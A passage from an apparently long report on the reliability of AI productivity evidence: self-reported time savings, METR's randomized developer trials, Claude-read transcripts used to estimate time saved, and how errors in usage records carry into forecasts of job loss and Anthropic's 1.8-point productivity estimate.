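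Some respondents may still have been too optimistic. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. They may know about difficulties that beginners overlook, or beginners may have simpler tasks. Estimates were also higher among people who delegated more to Claude. Anthropic suggests that delegating teaches people what AI can do, but also that people who already believe in AI may delegate more.

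The average estimate is probably also higher because women made up only 12% of the sample. Their share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations, and people with fewer automated sessions gave lower estimates.

Linking a survey to logs could also show whether people misstate how much they use AI. Anthropic linked the two to compare opinions with usage, so its results don't settle that question.

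### When a firm orders twice the output

Even honest, purposeful use of AI may not produce much more finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product.

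Among the study's 802 developers, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much AI contributed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. The size of the gain is uncertain because two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

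The evidence suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose when individuals adopted AI, not when the company announced the goal. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, AI can write longer code than a job needs, so larger pull requests don't prove that developers accomplished more. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't measure the value of the added code.

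The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But some faults may have gone unnoticed, because people were also checking less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Spending on AI was a poor measure of how much output increased. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Heavy users increased their output most, which is consistent with Amazon's memo, but productive developers may use more AI because they have more work to do.

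### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code. They matched each AI adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier, before AI tools were as common. The combined effect of three generations of tools shrank at each stage of production:

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
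|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An analyst who treated commits as output would therefore report a gain of 180%, six times the 30% increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both inputs start at 1 and, for illustration, have equal weight, one stage of production looks like this:

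output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without any more human effort raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The two studies don't contradict each other. He and colleagues found that pull requests doubled, which is close to the 2.5-fold effect on pull requests in the GitHub data. Their company may also have seen a much smaller increase in finished products. It used AI to review code, which avoided part of the review bottleneck and may have helped it merge so many changes.

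Release counts may also understate output. A team that releases software once a month may keep to that schedule while putting more into each release. If releases rose by 30% and each contained twice as much useful work, output would be up by 160%.

Much of the extra code may have little value. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four online marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Users may need longer to find the additional apps, or the apps may not be very good. The marketplaces also don't include most software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, including the kind He and colleagues studied.

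## How reliable are estimates of the time AI saves?

The time AI saves on a task is the difference between how long the task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. A timesheet can record the first, but people rarely repeat a task without AI to measure the second. Researchers estimate the savings by asking workers, by randomly withholding AI from some tasks, or by having a language model read a conversation with the AI and judge both times.

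### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known check on workers' estimates in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

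A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. Their estimates were too favorable by about 40 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers had some sense of how long tasks take. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They could also tell roughly where AI would be more useful, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they overestimated how much time AI saved overall, as the office workers overestimated their computer use.

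The measured times in this trial came from work logs in which developers reported their own minutes. METR paid them $150 an hour, which gave them a reason to round up. But padding every entry by the same proportion wouldn't change the percentage difference between tasks with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also repeated the calculation using the length of developers' screen recordings. This gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' entries for the same tasks, so errors in the logs probably don't explain the slowdown.

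The slowdown result is dated. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects that they knew very well. The gap between what they believed and what was measured will stay relevant longer, but it comes from 16 people. METR knows of no other field experiment that also surveyed its participants about the same measure, so there is little basis for subtracting 40 points from the estimates in other surveys. Workers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants did so with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

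### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, gave the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
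| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR (2026) also calls the new data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, mainly because developers kept work out of the trial. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did participate, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

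If developers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up most, a trial can miss most of the effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length, where AI would cut the time for five by 80% and for the other five by 10%, an average saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the second five, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI (one finished none). METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favored a large effect, it estimated a speedup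 of about 20%. This is a useful sensitivity test, but the true figure could be higher because nobody recorded how long the withheld tasks took.

### Several agents at once

Some developers also told METR they found it hard to report their time when they used agents, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. For example, a developer might have two tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With an agent, each task needs 10 minutes of instructions, 40 minutes of unattended work by the agent and 10 minutes of checking. If the developer instructs one agent, then a second, and checks each result as it arrives, both tasks are done in 70 minutes.

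| What the developer logs | Total for both tasks | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish of each task, added up | 120 minutes | 0% |
| Time from the first start to the last finish | 70 minutes | 42% |
| Active minutes only | 40 minutes | 67% |

The time the developer spent on the two tasks depends on what they did during the half hour when both agents were running. It was 40 minutes if they worked on another project and 70 if they watched the screen. In the first trial, METR told developers to log only active time, but that is hard to do from memory after an afternoon of switching between agents.

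METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that avoids both problems. Everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model, so nobody could withhold tasks. Each person had eight hours of active time, which excluded time spent waiting for an agent. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But both groups used AI, so the result measures the advantage of the newer model over the older one on one task, not the time saved compared with working unaided.

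### What workers reported in 2026

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover far more kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead about the value they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

METR expected the answers about speed to be higher than those about value, because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very useful. It had less reason to expect the answers to its questions about value to differ from each other. It asked people what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI, and also how long the same value would have taken them without it. Someone who could have produced half the value should say that all of it would have taken twice as long, but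 the two sets of answers didn't match well.

There are other reasons to treat METR's survey estimates with caution. Only about a third of respondents passed all of METR's tests for inconsistent or implausible answers. The most common failure was a breakdown of working time that added up to an impossible total. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

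*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who also reported large savings, averaging just under seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, so a survey of weekly working hours could show no change. They also reported spending substantial time verifying what AI produced, which Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes as giving back some of the gains. A scientist who saves seven hours of coding and then spends two hours checking the code has saved five hours, but could easily report seven.

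Surveys of the general workforce give smaller figures. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported saving an average of 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported saving almost no time, and a few said AI had made their work take longer.

The average also depends heavily on a few people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, analyzed a survey of 38,375 US adults from the summer of 2026. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight hours a week or more accounted for over half of all the hours reported saved. If they saved only half as much as they said, the total would fall by more than a quarter. Eight hours is also one full working day, so some people may have given it as a convenient guess.

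How much people like a tool is a poor measure of how much time it saves them. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. After METR's first trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using the AI code editor Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be a good reason to use it even when it isn't faster.

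As workers get used to AI, they may also find it harder to imagine working without it. System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) had begun to judge even their manual work against the speed they reached with AI. If the old pace now feels slow, workers may overestimate how long tasks used to take.

### Estimates from a model that reads transcripts

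Transcripts offer a way to estimate savings without asking anyone. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory took 100,000 conversations from the Claude app and had Claude read each one twice. One prompt asked how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same work without AI. The other asked how many minutes the user had spent doing it with Claude. The saving is then

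time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI).

By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cuts the time by about 80%. The estimated savings varied widely by task, with about 95% for compiling information from reports but 20% for checking diagnostic images. At the extreme, Claude estimated that users developed a curriculum in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours.

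Both times in the formula are guesses. A transcript shows what the user typed, but not how long they spent reading the answer or what they did with it afterward. Claude was prompted to allow for reading, reviewing and relevant work outside the conversation, but any time it added for these is also a guess.

Tamkin and McCrory first checked whether Claude's time estimates stayed stable when they reworded the prompt, for example by changing an "employee with appropriate skills" to a "skilled professional". Across 1,800 conversations, the correlations between the estimates were 0.89 to 0.93. The estimates therefore don't depend mainly on the wording, but a model that always doubled the true time could produce equally high correlations.

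### The check against project tickets

Tamkin and McCrory ran a better test, comparing Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The tasks came from open-source projects that used Jira, a program in which teams keep a "ticket" for each piece of work. The tickets included the developers' own estimates and the time they recorded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only each ticket's title and description.

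| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after seeing ten tickets with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures only whether the estimates put the tasks in the right order. Claude did this nearly as well as the developers, even though they knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. The log-scale correlation also reflects how many times longer one task is than another. Its square is the share of the variation in log task time that the estimates explain, which is 45% for the developers and 21% for Claude. Anthropic's description of Claude as "only slightly worse" therefore fits its ranking of the tasks better than its estimates of their relative lengths.

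Claude also overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated the length of long ones. For example, if two tasks take 30 minutes and 20 hours, and a model estimates 2 hours and 8 hours, it gets the order right but makes the longer task look 4 times as long as the shorter one instead of 40 times. Overall, Claude overestimated more often than it underestimated. Overestimating how long a task takes without AI makes the time saved look too large.

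The recorded times deserve scrutiny as well, because they are also work logs. Anthropic doesn't say how the developers recorded them. Jira lets people type in the hours they spent, often after the work is done, so the entries can have all the usual faults of timesheets. Random errors in them would make every estimate look worse than it is:

measured correlation = correlation with true time × √(share of variation in the log that is real).

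If half the variation in the recorded times were noise, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only 0.71 with them. Claude's estimates, which have a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, would then have a correlation of 0.65 with the true times.

Other errors could make the developers' estimates look more accurate than they are. Someone who estimated four hours for a ticket, and sees that estimate while filling in the log, may well enter four. The developers' estimates would then match the log partly because they had influenced it, as auditors' hours can match a budget when staff leave out the hours that exceed it. Claude's estimates didn't influence the log, so the true gap between Claude and the developers could be narrower than the table suggests. Claude's overestimation may also look larger than it is if developers forgot to log some of their time.

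Even a perfect set of tickets would leave the main result largely untested. The tickets contain no estimate of how long the work would take with Claude, so they can't be used to check the 80% saving. They also cover only software, while the conversations included legal work, teaching and menu planning. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they lack real-world data to validate the savings.

### METR's transcripts

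METR tried a similar method in early 2026 on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A model summarized the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer would need to produce the same successful output. To estimate the time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message, rather than asking a model to guess. Each window counted once even if the person was using several agents, which avoids the double counting in the earlier example.

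Like other activity traces, this method misses quiet work. Someone who sends a message at 9:01, reads the agent's code for half an hour and replies at 9:32 gets credit for two ten-minute windows, or 20 minutes, although the work took 31. The method also overstates short visits, because a message that takes 20 seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates of how long work would have taken without AI. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a log-scale correlation of 0.83. This isn't comparable to the 0.46 in Anthropic's test, which compared estimates with logged times rather than with other estimates. If people and models both overestimate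 how long a specialist would take, their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

Across the seven people, the estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time with it. METR treats these figures as a "soft upper bound" on the real gain. The person with the largest savings kept an average of 2.3 main agents running and used Claude Code for about 11.3 hours on each active day, with a savings factor of 11.6. Multiplying those hours by the savings factor gives roughly 130 hours of ordinary engineering work per day, or more than three working weeks, which shows why the figures are treated as an upper bound.

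METR also asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days. Every answer was lower than the main estimate from that person's transcripts. This suggests that the transcript method overestimates the speedup, since workers in METR's first trial had been far too optimistic in their own estimates. But these staff worked at METR, so they had good reason to be wary of overestimating.

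### Checking, rework and failed attempts

Much of the work that reduces the time saved happens outside the transcript. In METR's first trial, screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. The system administrators said they had to write repeated prompts and verify the results, and that nobody counted this effort when judging productivity.

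Some checking appears in transcripts. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, including by asking it to clarify, check or revise its work. But transcripts don't show when a scientist compares a result with a published paper or reruns an analysis in the laboratory.

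When the estimated time with AI is short, missing even a modest amount of the user's time has a large effect on the estimated saving. Anthropic's average task is estimated to take 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it. If Claude's estimate missed 20 minutes the user spent checking the result elsewhere, the real total is 38 minutes and the saving falls from 80% to 58%. If a professional would also have needed only 60 minutes without AI, the saving falls further, to 37%.

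Time lost to a failed attempt with AI can be mistaken for time saved. Someone might spend 30 minutes trying to fix a bug with AI, give up, and fix it by hand in an hour. Using AI made the job 30 minutes longer. But if the model reading the transcript misclassifies the attempt as a success, it will estimate that AI cut an hour's work to 30 minutes. One developer in METR's first trial described wasting at least an hour on a failed attempt before throwing out the AI's changes.

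METR told its model to count failed work as zero minutes, while the person's time still counted in full. Anthropic's published prompt refers to the tasks "done by the Assistant" and gives no rule for failures. METR's rule helps only if the model detects the failure, and the model tended to count work as successful when a user left without complaining. Because the model processed each transcript separately, it also missed when people started a new session to retry a failed task or undid earlier progress, so two sessions on the same bug could count as two successful fixes.

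A transcript also rarely shows how quickly the user works. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which AI design tools saved participants 20% of their time overall. Product managers gained most and saved time on simpler tasks, while product designers saved time only on the most complex task. A model that compares everyone with a "competent professional" might estimate the same saving for a manager and a designer who make the same request. METR notes that its staff mostly do work they specialize in, so a generic engineer would take longer and the estimated savings are too large. The same comparison could underestimate the savings for a beginner.

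### Tasks nobody would otherwise have done

A researcher might spend ten minutes getting an agent to make an interactive chart that would take a day to build by hand. The transcript would seem to show a saving of almost a whole day, even if the researcher would never have built the chart without AI and so saved no time. The chart may still be useful, though probably not worth a day's work.

Tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", seem to be common. One staff member judged that 3.5 of the eight code changes in their sample were of this kind, and these made up about 47% of the time the sample was estimated to take without AI. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. In the most extreme transcript, a user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The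 model estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes, giving a savings factor of 196, but few people would spend 13 hours on such a comparison.

METR (2026) uses the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes to show how much the choice of tasks matters. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, they now complete four documents and eight code changes a day.

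The old mix of work took eight hours before AI and would take six now, a productivity gain of 33%. The new mix would have taken 12 hours before AI and takes eight now, a gain of 50%. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between these two figures. For example, if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The gap widens quickly as AI improves. In METR's second example, a code change used to take five hours and now takes one:

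| What the analyst compares | AI doubles coding speed | AI makes coding five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old mix of tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value produced | +41% | +124% |
| Time for the new mix of tasks | +50% | +200% |

Transcripts can contain only the new mix of work, and only the part of it that people brought to AI. This is METR's main reason for thinking that Anthropic's estimated time saving of 80% is too high when applied to whole O*NET tasks, as Anthropic did to extrapolate to the national economy. For example, suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on the O*NET task of preparing documents, and uses Claude only for memos that would have taken two of those hours. Even if Claude's estimate for every memo is right, an 80% saving on the memos frees 1.6 hours, or 16% of the time spent on the task.

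## How far do these errors change estimates and forecasts of job loss?

Errors in AI usage records affect a finding about jobs only if the finding depends on those records. Of three prominent studies of US jobs since ChatGPT's release, one uses Claude usage records to decide which workers are exposed. The other two would have the same main result without chat logs.

### Three studies of jobs so far

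Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among workers with an exposure score of zero. They found that the gap between the two groups has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their test would detect a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, which they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", but it would probably miss a rise of half a percentage point.

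They found more signs of change in hiring. Each month, about 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 started a job in an unexposed occupation, and this rate stayed steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% below its 2022 level, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. Surveys also record job changes badly. In the check by Borjas and Hamermesh, more than half of the people who had moved in and out of work contradicted themselves.

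*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job loss.

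In the previous version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a relative decline of 16%. That figure came from a model that adjusts for shocks to individual firms, so the difference between 16% and 19% isn't a trend. By the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 and more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The risk of claiming benefits began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward. In the LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before late 2022.

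Interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, are another possible explanation. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. When they left interest rates out, they found a large effect of exposure in the same data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. But they estimated that sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods.

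In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue that interest rates don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added stronger evidence in August 2026, showing that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Both teams may also be right about the workers they cover, since many graduates looking for a first job can't claim unemployment insurance.

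### What the usage records add

| Study | Record of jobs | Exposure score for the main result | Role of Claude's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Current Population Survey | Observed exposure | Help decide which workers count as exposed |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls | 2023 rubric, rated by GPT-4 | Separate automated from augmentative use |
| Frank and colleagues | Insurance claims | Theoretical exposure | Provide a robustness check |

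Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their most direct evidence that AI is responsible for job loss from records of Claude use. They compared occupations by their overall Claude use and by how much of it was automated or augmentative. In the data released in March 2025, occupations with one standard deviation more automated use had employment growth 9.8 percentage points lower among the youngest workers. With later releases, the difference was 8.4 points. The estimate for augmentative use changed from +1.6 to −1.0 points, but neither estimate differed significantly from zero.

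The result for automated use therefore held when the data changed, which is reassuring because Yin and Ogut found that one estimate nearly doubled between releases. But comparing releases would not reveal an error that they all share. For example, Claude classifies conversations as automated or not, and if it tends to misclassify them, some occupations could be in the wrong group in every release.

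For Massenkoff and McCrory, errors in the exposure score are more likely to hide an effect than to create one. Suppose AI has raised unemployment by 1.4 points among workers who are truly exposed. If a fifth of the group labeled "exposed" isn't, and a tenth of the group labeled "unexposed" is, the measured gap will be

1.4 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.98 points.

The smallest change the test can detect is about 1.4 points, so a smaller true effect could go unnoticed. Any shock to well-paid office work could also look like an effect of AI, because the exposed group earns 47% more than the other group and is almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

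The same problem affects the payroll study, where it seems more serious than any error in Claude's logs. In their main regression sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9 points once they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. They argue that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. They therefore treat the two figures as a range.

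The choice of employment data matters even more. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. ADP's sample has too many large firms. About 30% of its records also lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in the missing titles where they could from the same worker's other months.

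### Who counts as exposed

Forecasts of job loss often start with a count of exposed workers. AI could speed up some tasks only with software that nobody has built yet, and Mouchel and colleagues tested how much the count depends on the credit given to those tasks. They counted US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, using the 2023 ratings and two versions of their own index. One version takes a plain average of seven models' ratings, and the other weights the models to fit Claude use.

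| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | New index, without usage data | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| A quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

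With the 2023 ratings, the count grows more than 13-fold from top to bottom. A forecaster who assumed that one exposed worker in ten would lose their job would predict either 550,000 or 7.4 million losses, depending on the count used, even with the same view of what AI can do. The new index varies less because its models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the disputed class, compared with 41% in the 2023 ratings.

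Whether the number of exposed workers has risen or fallen since 2023 depends on how much credit is given for unbuilt software. The new index shows more exposed workers than the old ratings with no credit, and fewer with full credit.

Fitting the index to Claude use lowers the count at every level of credit. About 92% of the tasks in the fit have no recorded Claude exposure, so the fit favors the model with the lowest ratings, and one low-rating model gets half the weight. The fitted index also shifts exposure toward better-paid work. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations that score above 0.5 falls from 4.7% under the 2023 ratings to 0.5% under the fitted index. Among the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. The score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21.

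Some of these changes also appear without Claude usage data, because the newer models rate tasks differently. But a retraining program based on the fitted index would favor the kind of people who already use Claude. Mouchel and colleagues sensibly recommend using the version without usage data to describe what AI can do.

### From chat shares to lost jobs

A productivity forecast can use chat shares to weight the gains from different tasks:

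economy's gain = share of work done with AI × Σ (task's share of chats × gain on that task).

Suppose people do a tenth of all work with AI. They use it for coding, where it raises productivity by 50%, and for answering emails, where it raises productivity by 10%. If coding is really 30% of this work and email is 70%, the average gain is 22% and the economy gains 2.2%. If the log shows 60% coding and 40% email, perhaps because coding takes more messages, the average gain appears to be 34% and the economy's gain 3.4%.

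The forecast is 55% too high, even though every estimate of how much AI helps was right. The error equals the share of work done with AI (0.10) times the share of chats in the wrong category (0.30) times the difference between the two tasks' gains (40 percentage points), which is 1.2 percentage points. If AI helped equally with both tasks, putting chats in the wrong category would not change the forecast.

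The error can get much larger when the forecaster turns productivity into jobs. The hours of work an economy needs are its output divided by its productivity. Suppose output grows by 2%:

| Productivity gain | Change in hours if output grows 2% | Change in hours if output grows 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (true shares) | −0.2% | +0.8% |
| 3.4% (wrong shares) | −1.4% | −0.4% |

If the wrong shares overstate the productivity gain by about half, the predicted loss of work is seven times too large with 2% growth. With 3% growth, they turn a gain in work into a predicted loss. A job forecast is the small difference between two larger numbers, so it is far more sensitive to errors than the productivity estimate behind it. It also needs an estimate of how much more people will buy when work gets cheaper, which neither timesheets nor chat logs contain.

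### Anthropic's 1.8 points

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. For each task, Anthropic took the logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with AI. It weighted the result by the task's share of the occupation's working time and the occupation's share of US wages, not by the task's share of chats. Claude estimated both times and the shares of working time, including 23% for programmers writing and maintaining code. Anthropic counted no gain for tasks missing from the sample and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years.

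A thousand extra conversations about a task that Anthropic already counts would therefore change the total little, but a newly counted task raises it. This makes the estimate very sensitive to the minimum number of conversations required to count a task. In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations instead of 100,000. It got 1.8 points again when it required at least 200 conversations per task, but about 5 points when it required only 15. Anthropic says it chose the higher minimum because this reproduced the earlier result, so the match doesn't confirm the 1.8.

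Errors in the time estimates matter about as much. Anthropic's average task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it, but the time with AI would be 38 minutes if Claude's estimate left out 20 minutes of checking. If every task were like this one, the 1.8 points would fall to about 1.0, because ln(90 ÷ 38) is only 54% of ln(90 ÷ 18). If the task also took only 60 minutes without AI, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.5.

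Anthropic made its own correction for reliability by multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it. It also tried different assumptions about how the tasks in a job depend on each other:

| Calculation | Added productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 points |
| Reduced for failures | 1.2 (Claude app) or 1.0 (API) |
| Slow tasks hold up the rest of the job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
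| Slow tasks hold up the job, and reduced for failures | 0.8 (Claude app) or 0.6 (API) |
| Workers shift toward the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, with rare tasks counted | about 5 |

The correction for failures may be too small. For example, if a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 with AI, and AI succeeds two times out of three, the average time is 10 + 60 ÷ 3 = 30 minutes, because the worker still has to do the task by hand after a failure. Anthropic's method multiplies the logarithm of the speedup by two-thirds, which gives an average of about 18 minutes. That would be right if workers used AI only for the parts of a task where it succeeds. The success rates also come from Claude's reading of the transcripts, so the correction depends on the same kind of record as the original estimate.

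But a much bigger error probably makes all these figures too low, because they are calculated as if AI will be no better in ten years than it was in late 2025. Frank and colleagues cite evidence that the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every three months since 2024. Anthropic says its estimate isn't a prediction and could be close to a lower bound as models improve. It seems reasonable to treat both the 1.8 points and the lower figure of about 1.0 as estimates for 2025 models only.

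### When the old time was padded

A company calculating how much time AI saves it may use timesheets for how long a task takes without AI. Suppose a task takes workers 80 minutes, they log 100, and AI does it in 20. The company will calculate a saving of 80 minutes, a third more than the true saving of 60.

The mistake raises the percentage saving only from 75% to 80%, so it is easy to miss until someone converts the hours saved into jobs. For a team that does 1,000 of these tasks a month, the true saving is 1,000 hours and the apparent saving is 1,333. At 160 hours per worker a month, the mistake raises the estimate from about six jobs to about eight.

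The padded figure may still predict the company's job cuts better than the true one. If the company has been paying for 100 minutes per task and finds that 20 are enough with AI, it may cut the other 80 whether or not anyone was working for all of them. Padding is therefore a bigger problem for estimates of productivity than for forecasts of layoffs.

When staff leave hours out of their work logs, the company underestimates how much time AI saves. If an audit task takes 100 minutes but staff log only 80, and AI does it in 20, the company will calculate a saving of 60 minutes instead of the true 80.

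### Agreement with official projections

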